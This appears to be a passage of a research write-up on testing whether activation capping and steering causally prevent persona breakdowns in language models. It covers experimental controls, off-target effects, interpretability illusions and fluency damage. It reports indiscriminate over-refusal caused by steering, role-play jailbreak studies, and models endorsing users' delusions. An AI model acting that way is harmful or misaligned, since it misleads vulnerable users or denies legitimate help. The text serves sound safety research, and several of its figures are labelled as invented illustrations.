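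*ContextEcho* tested steering on Qwen 3 32B at doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where 1 is the whole gap between the model's projection after a long coding transcript and its projection without one. The projection rose with the dose, but the judge's score for assistant-like manner fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation between projection and score was −0.80. If this is a rank correlation across the four doses, one at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance a third of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that steering failed to restore the manner than that it made the manner worse. It also edited only layer 32, and later layers may have rebuilt some of the gap.

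### Separating the cap from the text it changes

In a free-running replay, the cap can affect a late reply directly or by changing the earlier replies. A two-by-two design can separate these effects by testing the late reply with and without the cap, after a history generated with the cap and after one generated without it.

Suppose the harmful reply is the tenth. One history is the original transcript up to the tenth user message. The other comes from a free-running replay with the cap on, stopped at the same message. The experimenter generates many tenth replies from each history, both with the cap off and with it on. Before generating the replies with the cap off, the model has to reread the whole history with the cap off, so that no edited activations remain. The harm rates in this table are invented.

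| History before the tenth reply | Cap off | Cap on | Reduction from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Produced under the cap | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Reduction from the history | 40 points | 30 points | |

The total effect is a drop from 60% to 15%, or 45 points. Turning on the cap first gives a drop of 15 points, and then changing the history gives another 30. Changing the history first gives a drop of 40 points, and then turning on the cap gives another 5. In either order, changing the history accounts for most of the total effect.

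The separate effects overlap. Starting from 60%, the cap alone lowers the rate of harmful replies by 15 points and the new history alone lowers it by 40. These add up to 55 points, 10 more than the 45-point drop from making both changes, perhaps because either change would prevent some of the same harmful replies. Assigning those 10 points to one cause or the other would be arbitrary, so the experimenter should report all four rates.

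The cap's direct effect on the tenth reply, given the original history, is only 15 points. The rest of its effect comes through the better history, which the cap helped to produce. But another intervention that improved the early replies might have helped just as much. Running the random and persona controls from the first turn, and using their histories in the same design, would show whether the Assistant Axis mattered during the early turns.

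The original transcript is also a biased comparison, because the experimenter chose it for having gone badly. A third history, from a free-running replay without the cap, corrects for this. Suppose this history leads to harm 35% of the time with the cap off. Then 25 of the 40 points between the original and capped histories come from rerunning the conversation, and only 15 come from capping the earlier turns. Some of the history effect may also come from user messages that no longer fit the replies before them. Capped histories will differ from run to run, so sampling a few replies from each of many histories is more informative than sampling hundreds from one.

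### Starting the cap at different turns

Timing tests show when the displacement has to be removed. Suppose it first appears in the fourth reply and the first harmful reply is the seventh. The experimenter can start the cap at the first, fifth or seventh reply, keeping the original text up to that point and letting the model write the rest.

If starting the cap at the seventh reply prevents the harm, the earlier text was not enough to sustain the breakdown. If the cap has to start by the fifth reply, the fifth and sixth replies probably helped lead the conversation toward harm, even though they were harmless themselves. Preventing the harm by capping from the fifth reply also makes it less likely that harmful text caused the displacement, because the model had not yet written any when the displacement appeared. A subtler change in the model's wording could still have come before the displacement.

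A cap that works only when applied from the first reply is harder to interpret, because it may have prevented the displacement from starting or made the model more careful before anything went wrong. To distinguish these, the experimenter can cap only the first three replies. Those replies had no displacement to remove, so a large benefit would suggest a general effect. Starting the cap earlier also edits more tokens, so each starting turn needs its own random control.

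These tests depend on knowing when the displacement begins, and it may begin at the first turn, leaving no earlier turn to cap. *ContextEcho*, which measured manner rather than activations, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already changed at the first step of a coding session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between the fifth and 25th steps. A pilot with five responses per step also found a change in Claude Haiku 4.5 at the first step, but a repeat with 25 responses did not confirm it. The experimenter should therefore estimate the start of the displacement from many baseline reruns.

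### Comparing the cap with written reminders

A text-only intervention, such as a reminder of how the model should behave, shows how much the replies can improve without editing the activations. It may well work better than the cap. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting outperformed every steering method they tested at getting two Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers. A reminder that outperforms the cap would not count against the displacement hypothesis, because the best remedy for a problem need not act on its cause.

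The reminder in *ContextEcho* was a single exchange of about 78 tokens. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrated a terse answer. The reminder restored an assistant-like manner in nearly all the models tested, including those that had drifted little. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.88 after meaningless filler text and 0.93 after a real coding session, so the session had hardly changed it. With the reminder, it scored 2.77, which is far more assistant-like than usual. *ContextEcho* therefore describes the effect as a general reset rather than a correction of drift.

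Further controls showed that the reminder's content mattered for Claude Sonnet 5's manner but made almost no difference to its formatting. The model's manner scored 1.54 after coding sessions with no reminder and 2.91 with it. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, an increase roughly a quarter to a half as large as the reminder's. On tasks with strict output formats, the model succeeded 82.1% of the time without an added exchange, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

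*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing and content of reminders in 1,200 conversations. Four models played students with ADHD, and the symptoms they had been told to show faded over 28 turns. Judge models rated the symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the full persona description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. An instruction to correct the specific behaviors that had changed slowed it by 87%. None stopped the decline completely.

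The 87% figure may be inflated, because the model that wrote the instructions was given item-by-item ratings from the same questionnaire that measured the outcome. Leins and colleagues also tested these instructions only when a change in the ratings triggered them. For the other two kinds of reminder, they found no overall evidence that triggering them this way worked better than a fixed schedule. The triggered reminders were also more frequent, with a median of four or five per conversation compared with three on the schedule.

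A cap also intervenes only when triggered, in this case by a threshold, but its success does not show that the timing matters. The experimenter can test this by adding the same amounts along the Assistant Axis at randomly chosen tokens. If harm falls just as much, pushing the model toward the Assistant helps regardless of when it is done.

A cap that reduces harm equally in displaced and undisplaced conversations probably works like the general reset in *ContextEcho*. It could be an excellent safeguard, but its success would be little evidence of what caused the breakdown, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The evidence that displacement matters is a larger reduction in harm in displaced conversations than in undisplaced ones.

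A reminder can also help test the displacement directly. The experimenter adds a reminder that prevents the breakdown and checks whether the projection returns to normal, a measurement *ContextEcho* did not make. If the projection does return to normal, the experimenter repeats the run with the reminder in place but holds the projection at its displaced value. If the harm returns, and an equally large edit along a random direction does not bring it back, the reminder probably worked by removing the displacement. If the replies stay safe, the reminder worked in another way, and the displacement was not enough to sustain the breakdown.

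## Off-target effects that can imitate a causal result

A cap can outperform random directions and still stop a breakdown without correcting its cause. Suppose that capping Qwen along the Assistant Axis makes it refuse to discuss consciousness. It would then stop telling the user that it has awakened, and the rate of delusional replies would fall to zero, even if Qwen's displacement along the axis had nothing to do with the original replies. Random edits would not make Qwen refuse, so comparing the cap with them would not reveal the problem.

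The refusals in this example are an off-target effect, a change in behavior that the intervention causes in addition to the one being tested. An off-target effect becomes a plausible rival explanation when the cap pushes caution past its usual level. If the displacement made the model less cautious than usual and the cap only restores the usual level, the lost caution may be how the displacement caused the breakdown. The experimenter therefore has to measure each affected behavior in normal conversations, in the baseline rerun and in the capped replay. If the model declines 5% of harmless requests in normal conversations and 2% during the breakdown, a rate of 5% under the cap is a return to normal. At a rate of 40%, the capped model refuses far more than normal, and those refusals may have prevented the breakdown.

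### Four changes that lower the score

| Change under the cap | How it could suppress the breakdown | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More refusal | A model that declines to answer cannot endorse a delusion | Make harmless requests after the same history and count refusals |
| More caution | The model hedges about every claim, true or false | Have the user state something true and check whether the model accepts it |
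| More formality | The judge may treat warm wording as endorsement | Exchange the styles of capped and uncapped replies, keep the claims, and score them again |
| More emotional distance | A cold model rarely claims a special bond with anyone | Replay healthy conversations about grief or worry and score empathy |

Harmful replies can fall because the model refuses more often, so refusals should be counted too. Suppose that under the cap harmful replies fall from 60% to 20%, refusals rise from 5% to 45%, and safe replies that engage with the user stay at 35%. The rise in refusals matches the whole drop in harmful replies. Discarding refusals does not solve the problem. The harm rate among the remaining replies still falls, from 63% to 36%, but this could be because the capped model refused the requests most likely to end badly. Harmless requests used to check for excessive refusal should be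 close to the subject of the breakdown. After a long exchange about machine awakening, a question about what philosophers mean by sentience is a better test than a request for a recipe.

The test for caution compares how the capped model responds to a deluded user's true and delusional statements. A user who claims the model has awakened might also mention having a worried relative and sleeping three hours a night. A normal Assistant would accept the statements about the relative and the sleep. If the capped model starts disputing all three statements equally, it has become less likely to agree with anything. General caution is a poor explanation if it disputes only the awakening.

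A formal tone can lower a reply's breakdown score without making the reply safer. Suppose a judge scores an effusive endorsement of a delusion at 8 out of 10 but the same endorsement in formal prose at 5. With a cutoff of 7, only the effusive version counts as a breakdown, although both make the same claim. To test for this, a second language model can rewrite the replies in each other's style, but a person should check that it has not added or softened any claims.

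Emotional distance matters most for behaviors such as claiming friendship or encouraging dependence. Lu and colleagues' capped models still offered support and largely kept their scores on an emotional-intelligence benchmark, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind. But a model can answer questions about emotions correctly and still write coldly to someone in distress, so the replies themselves need scoring.

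When one of these changes does appear, the experimenter can test whether it stopped the breakdown. For formality, the experimenter leaves the activations unedited and adds a system prompt that asks for formal answers. If the breakdown stops while the projection at the capped layers remains displaced, formality is enough to stop it. The experimenter must check the projection because asking for formality may itself move the model toward the Assistant. The experimenter can then apply the cap and ask for informal answers. If the replies become informal again and the breakdown does not return, the cap's effect did not depend on formality.

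### Refusal in role-play prompts

Excess refusal is a problem for edits like these. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied prompts that use role-play to get harmful answers from open-weight models. They paired each harmful request with a benign one with the same topic and format. They added and removed parts of the role-play, including the persona and the fictional scenario, and recorded how each part changed the activations at the tokens that open the model's reply. They then steered against the average change to test whether it affected the answer.

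With no persona in the prompt, steering against the scenario's effect reduced how often the models answered harmful requests, by 54.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 71.7 points in Gemma-2-9B. It also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A test with only harmful requests would have made the steering look like a repair of the models' safety training. Gemma's refusals rose more on benign requests than on harmful ones, so the steering seems to have made it refuse almost indiscriminately.

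Adding a persona to the prompt also changed the results. The corresponding edit then reduced harmful answers by only 14.1 points in Llama, and an effect of 13.2 points in Qwen3-14B disappeared. Gemma's reduction hardly changed, at 68.1 points. A cap's side effects on plain prompts may therefore differ from those after a long conversation has changed the model's persona, so an experimenter has to measure them with harmless requests that follow the same history as the breakdown.

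Chowdhury and colleagues wrote the benign requests themselves, and nobody independently validated them. Two were faulty, but leaving those pairs out changed no result by more than 0.81 points. More importantly, the experiment tested only steering at a single layer. A cap leaves many tokens unchanged, so it might cause fewer refusals than steering does. None of the four benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used to check their cap was designed to count refusals of harmless requests.

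### How steering one behavior changes others

An edit might change many behaviors besides refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviors, including empathy, humor, thoroughness and the clarity of code explanations, in three open-weight models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They built a difference-of-means direction for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behavior and the other suppressing it. Steering reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of the directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

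The team added each of these directions at a middle layer, at five strengths, while the model answered 96 prompts. The prompts came from six contexts, including emotional support, coding and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in a behavior can be measured only where the behavior might appear. Empathy, for instance, rarely appears in answers to math problems. With four replies to each prompt at each strength, this took about 128,000 replies per model. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

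For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for behavior $j$ at different strengths of steering toward behavior $i$. The average slope over the prompts is $M_{ij}$, one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. Its rows are the steered behaviors and its columns the measured ones. Since some directions tolerate stronger steering than others before the text degenerates, they multiplied each slope by the width $w_i$ of the usable range:

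$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}.$$

If steering toward empathy raises the refusal score by 5 points per unit of strength, and the usable range runs from −0.04 to 0.04, then $\Delta_{ij}$ is 0.4 points.

Steering one behavior had a statistically significant effect on 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of those tested. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions in a small control. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative (volunteering help the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points.

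A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Directions that made the model elaborate also tended to increase its initiative and its use of examples, while directions toward terseness had the opposite effect. Elaboration is therefore worth checking in a persona experiment, because a terse reply has fewer sentences in which to endorse a delusion and less room for a caveat or a suggestion to see a doctor. Measuring word counts would not be enough, because reply length explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects.

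Many effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot represent this asymmetry because it is symmetric. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

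The similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction was no better as a warning, since it did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusal. An Assistant Axis perpendicular to the refusal direction could still make a model refuse more. Cosine similarity measures how much two directions overlap at the edited layer, but the behavior also depends on how later layers process the edited activation.

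### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues try to predict side effects by estimating what those later layers do. They begin with 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model and train a linear probe for each behavior, which estimates the judge's score from the activation at a later layer. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts this later activation from the one at the layer where steering would take place, four or five layers earlier. If $v_i$ is the steering direction and $r_j$ is the probe for behavior $j$, the forecast is

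$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j\rangle .$$

For example, let $v_i = (1, 0)$ and $r_j = (0.2, 0.9)$. Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that steering will increase the behavior. But if the layers in between turn $v_i$ into $(0.5, -0.8)$, the dot product becomes $0.1 - 0.72 = -0.62$, which suggests a decrease.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviors whose side effects they had held out. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign (increase or decrease) right for 68% to 78%, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on its own top tenth, with 66% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method had a clearer advantage in ranking a behavior's side effects from most negative to most positive. Its average rank correlation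 with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

The method is worse at predicting which effects will be large. The top tenth of its predicted effects contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. A simpler rule, which ranks behaviors by how much they usually respond to steering, found large effects more reliably, but it only works if someone has already measured a cross-effect matrix.

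The measurements also rely heavily on one judge model. A human rater scored replies for 15 important behaviors, and agreement with the judge met the team's criterion for only four, though these included empathy and detecting harmful intent.

### Choosing which side effects to measure

An experimenter testing a persona direction could use these forecasts to decide what to measure besides the breakdown. They would collect ordinary replies from the model under test, including some to distressed users, and have a judge score them for a list of behaviors. They would then fit $W$ from the last capped layer to a slightly later layer and apply the formula with the Assistant Axis as $v_i$.

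Suppose the forecast is that capping will make the model refuse more, take more initiative, show less empathy and use fewer analogies. More refusals could prevent any harmful answer, and less empathy could prevent claims of a special relationship, so both belong on the list of off-target effects that could imitate a causal result. More initiative belongs there too, because a model that volunteers advice may recommend a doctor whatever its persona. Using fewer analogies is unlikely to stop a breakdown, so the experimenter could leave it out.

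The forecast should only be used to add behaviors to the list, not to remove them. It misses most large effects, so a forecast of no change in refusal is a weak reason to skip the test for refusal. Behaviors that respond to many kinds of steering, such as initiative and giving examples, belong on the list whatever the forecast. The experimenter should fix the list, like the definition of the breakdown, before generating any capped replies, then measure the actual effects in those replies.

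Nobody seems to have tested this method on activation capping. Its forecasts of whether a behavior will increase or decrease could still be correct, because a cap always pushes activations toward the Assistant. But the push varies from token to token, the cap acts at several layers, and a matrix fitted to ordinary replies may not describe the displaced activations in a breakdown. Calibrating the method on a few healthy conversations with the cap on would show whether its forecasts are useful.

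### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

Even an edit that produces exactly the expected reply can do so through a part of the network that was inactive in the original run. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a very small network.

The network takes a number $x$, turns it into three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output

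$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Now let the input be 1, so that the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$, and try to make the network behave as if the input were 5, which would give $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_3$ produces $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve $h_3$ at all, also works. The projections for the two inputs are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. Adding their difference along $v$ gives

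$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

The projection along $v$ differs between the inputs only because $h_1$ differs, and the edit changes the output only because it moves $h_2$ away from zero. The edit leaves $h_3$ at its old value of 1 and creates a route that the network never uses on its own. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network carries its input along $v$.

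Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences such as "After John and Mary arrived, John handed a book to". They searched one of its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when patched. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network could not read, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

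By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average. The effect was 140.7%, and 127.5% remained after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction did carry information about the order of the names.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling the result an illusion. They apply the same removal test to $h_3$, the value that carries the input in the small network. The output depends only on the part of an edit along $(0, 2, 1)$, so they remove the rest of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine fails their test.

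This result depends on whether the remainder keeps its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure in this example, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the failure worse. The test still doesn't distinguish the two directions, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it.

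Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments on real models found anything important. In the name experiment, the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part matters if changing it removes half of the preference, even if the answer stays the same. In their experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not work for any others.

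The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that can control the output as a real fact about the network's structure, even if its effects are normally invisible. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that such directions may be little more than a consequence of linear algebra, since they could find one even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. But they also conceded that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that they had no general definition of a true explanation.

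An experimenter studying a breakdown does not have to settle this dispute, because the aim is to find what produced the reply in a particular conversation. A pathway that was inactive throughout that conversation did not produce the reply, whether or not it belongs to the model's mechanism in some broader sense.

### Whether capping has the same problem

Activation capping is less likely to have the exact problem seen in the small network, because its direction is a difference of means, computed only from activations that the model really produced. The misleading direction in GPT-2 Small came from a search for whatever changed the output, and such a search can easily find dormant pathways. In the small network, the difference between the hidden values for inputs 5 and 1 is $(4, 0, 4)$. Patching along this direction turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(5, 0, 5)$, which is what an input of 5 would produce,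 and $h_2$ stays at zero. Choosing the capped layers or the threshold by how much the replies improve would bring back some of the risk, because that is also a search for whatever changes the output.

Capping also acts on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening in experiments like these. Everything earlier layers compute at a token has to pass through the residual stream, so the information can't bypass the edit at that token. They searched GPT-2 Small's residual stream for a direction that every later component ignored and found none.

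However, capping makes the projection normal but leaves the rest of the activation as it was, so the result may be a combination that does not normally occur. As in the earlier examples, let the persona direction be $(0, 1)$, so that the second number is the projection. Suppose a normal reply has the activation $(0, -1)$ and the breakdown has $(3, -4)$. The breakdown has also shifted the first number, which the persona direction does not measure. A cap at −1 produces $(3, -1)$, which occurs in neither conversation.

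Now suppose that a later layer contains a unit that computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2)$ and makes the model more likely to refuse.

| Activation | Sum of the two numbers | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply, (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Breakdown, (3, −4) | −1 | 0 |
| Capped breakdown, (3, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The cap may activate a unit that is inactive in both the normal reply and the breakdown. If this makes the model refuse, the breakdown stops, the projection is normal and the manipulation check succeeds, even though the unit had nothing to do with the original difference between the normal reply and the breakdown.

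A real model has many units that respond to combinations of values, so this could happen even with a well-chosen direction. To check, the experimenter can have the model read the same text with and without the cap and list the units, or sparse-autoencoder features, that are active only with the cap. The experimenter then selects those that are also inactive in normal replies and repeats the capped replay while holding them at zero. If the breakdown returns, the cap worked through a dormant pathway. If it does not, these units were not needed for the improvement, although the cap may have activated others that the search missed.

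As another check, the experimenter can take the activation at the token just before the reply in a matched conversation that went well, and patch all of it into the breakdown at the same layer. If this doesn't improve the reply but a cap at the same token and layer does, the cap's success is suspicious, as it was for the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small. If the full replacement works, the result is less informative, because the replacement also brings in everything else that made the matched conversation go well.

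The experimenter can also shift the rest of the activation along with the projection. In the example, adding $(-3, 3)$ to the breakdown activation gives $(0, -1)$, the normal activation, and the refusal unit stays inactive. If the breakdown stops with the cap but continues with this fuller correction, the mismatch created by the cap probably caused the improvement. If both edits stop it, a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation. But the fuller correction also changes the first number, so its success cannot show that the persona direction was responsible.

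## Degraded fluency and how to score it

A cap can also stop a breakdown by leaving the model unable to write properly. If Qwen answers a question about its awakening by repeating half a sentence forty times, a judge that checks only for delusional claims will score the reply as good, because it doesn't endorse the user's delusion. The problem would be obvious in the transcripts, but a table of harm rates would not show it.

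### How a strong edit damages text

During training, a model's later layers learn to work with the activations that earlier layers normally produce. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which develops a sparse form of steering, explains that adding a fixed vector may move the activations outside this normal range. As the steering gets stronger or accumulates over many tokens, the activations can take on an unusual length or direction, and the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. Each badly chosen word also becomes context for the next ones, so one bad word can lead to others.

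The damage can take several forms. These invented replies all answer a user who has written, "My sister thinks I'm losing touch with reality."

| Damage | Reply |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "It is important to talk. It is important to talk. It is important to talk." |
| Lost topic | "Households come in many sizes, and most have become smaller over time." |
| Generic reply | "Thank you for sharing. Everyone's situation is different." |
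| Abrupt ending | "That must be hard to hear. Your sister may" |

These replies neither endorse a delusion nor help the user. The generic reply is the easiest to overlook because it is grammatical and polite. The reply that ends abruptly could have gone on to say that the sister "may" have a point or that she "may" be unable to see what the user sees.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* reduces the damage in two ways, but both would complicate a causal test. One is to rescale each steered activation to its original length. In the earlier example, a cap turned $(3, -4)$, which has length 5, into $(3, -1)$, which has length 3.2. Rescaling that to length 5 gives about $(4.7, -1.6)$. This moves the projection back below the threshold of −1 and changes the first number, which the cap was supposed to leave alone.

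A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. It hides repetition, a symptom of the damage, without repairing the activations. An experimenter who uses one should apply the same penalty in the baseline rerun.

### Why a harm judge may count damage as success

Some judge prompts count damaged text as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, instructs three judge models to consider an answer safe if it is incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical. The judges' majority label matched human annotations about 94% of the time. The rule is reasonable for measuring how dangerous a model's answers are, because nobody can follow instructions that make no sense. In a causal test, however, every reply that the model was too damaged to finish would count as a success for the cap. High agreement with human annotators would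 not reveal this problem if they followed the same rule.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and rate degraded text as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes models that answered safety questions with single characters after fine-tuning on multiple-choice tasks. LlamaGuard-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated many of these answers unsafe. With a judge like this, a cap that damaged the text could seem to make the model more harmful.

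The judge therefore needs to record damage separately from harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate labels for harmful replies, gibberish, and gibberish that contains harmful elements. The last label would be useful in a delusion experiment, where a model might repeat "You are the chosen one" twenty times.

### How much damage steering has caused

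In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found losses of fluency when they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, sycophancy, writing styles and impressions of public figures. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 and added it there at strengths from 1 to 20. They compared the results with those from prompts that told Llama or a GPT-4 model to adopt the behavior. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the behavior, coherence and relevance, with a separate request for each.

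Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance to the user's question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Bas and Novak found that steered replies were more often repetitive or unconnected to the question.

These averages don't predict the effects of activation capping. They cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths well beyond the useful range, and coherence approached zero at the highest strengths. Unlike a cap, the steering also pushed every token equally, usually toward an unusual character.

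As steering strength increased, the intended trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Garbled text does not express much of any trait. A breakdown rate that keeps falling as the cap gets stricter could also be due to garbled text, so a test of several thresholds needs a coherence score at each one.

Damage can also vary between models. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, studied eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, in four models. They identified the roles and stages of reasoning that best predicted a correct answer, then steered each model toward or away from those roles in the paragraphs at those stages. They tested the steering on 504 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro.

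| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Herrmann and colleagues did not estimate statistical significance. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, each difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Chance could then explain the three improvements but is unlikely to explain Phi's 14.5-point drop. The actual margin is probably somewhat smaller because both runs used the same questions.

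The cause of the drop is unknown. Herrmann and colleagues suggest reading Phi's steered answers to see whether the text had deteriorated or the steering had activated a role at the wrong time. They had also chosen the layers and strengths using a different set of personas, and Phi received the largest multiplier of the four models. An experimenter who replays a conversation on a substitute model therefore can't rely on a fluency check done on another model.

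### An example with 200 replies per arm

Suppose an experimenter generates 200 replies in the baseline rerun and 200 with the cap, and sorts them into three categories. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Baseline | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (40%) | 30 (15%) |
| Safe and coherent | 115 (57.5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Incoherent | 5 (2.5%) | 70 (35%) |

The cap reduced harmful replies from 40% to 15%, but the number of safe and coherent replies also fell, from 115 to 100. It would have risen to 165 if the cap had turned 50 harmful replies into good ones. Only incoherent replies increased, so a judge asked only about harm would make the cap look more successful than it was.

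As with refusals, leaving out the incoherent replies does not solve the problem. The harm rate would then fall from 41% (80 of 195) in the baseline to 23% (30 of 130) with the cap, but the cap may not have corrected any replies. It could have produced the capped column in the table by garbling 50 replies that would have been harmful and 15 that would have been safe, if another 5 would have been incoherent anyway.

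Such selective damage is plausible because a cap makes its largest edits to the most displaced replies. If displacement and harm are correlated for any reason, these replies are also the most likely to be harmful. Dropping incoherent replies then removes many of the hardest cases from the capped arm and almost none from the baseline.

A more cautious approach is to ask what the harm rate would have been if the cap had made the same correction without damaging the text. The 70 incoherent replies might all have been safe, or they might all have been harmful, so the rate lies between

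$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{30 + 70}{200} = 50\%.$$

The same calculation for the baseline gives 40% to 42.5%, so the results are compatible with anything from a 27.5-point fall to a 10-point rise. If 50 of the 70 incoherent replies would have been harmful, the cap's apparent benefit over the 40% baseline disappears.

The distance between these bounds is the share of incoherent replies, so generating more replies would not narrow them, but reducing the damage to fluency would. Suppose a slightly weaker cap gave 35 harmful replies, 155 safe and coherent ones, and 10 incoherent ones. The observed harm rate would be a little higher, at 17.5%, but the upper bound would be only 22.5%, far below the baseline. The weaker cap would provide much better evidence, provided that it still removed the displacement.

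### What perplexity and short benchmarks miss

Steering can damage text. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) criticized many studies for ignoring or underestimating this damage. They recommended testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring changes in perplexity on high-quality text. Both tests can detect a general loss of ability, but they can miss damage to the replies that matter in a replay.

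Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)\right).$$

Lower perplexity normally indicates more natural text, but repetition can also lower it because repeated text is easy to predict. If every token in a reply has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If the second half of the reply instead repeats one phrase, and each of those tokens has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls to 3.3, so the broken reply gets a better score.

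A good reply can also have a high perplexity, since a sober tenth reply is improbable after nine that encourage a delusion. Braun and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty: steering a model away from toxic language should raise its perplexity on toxic text, and this does not mean that its writing has deteriorated.

Benchmark scores and perplexity have missed serious damage to coherence. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along directions for six personas. For all but the hallucination persona, scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the models' ordinary replies incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker steering strengths. Perplexity roughly tracked coherence in Llama but did not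 clearly track it in Qwen.

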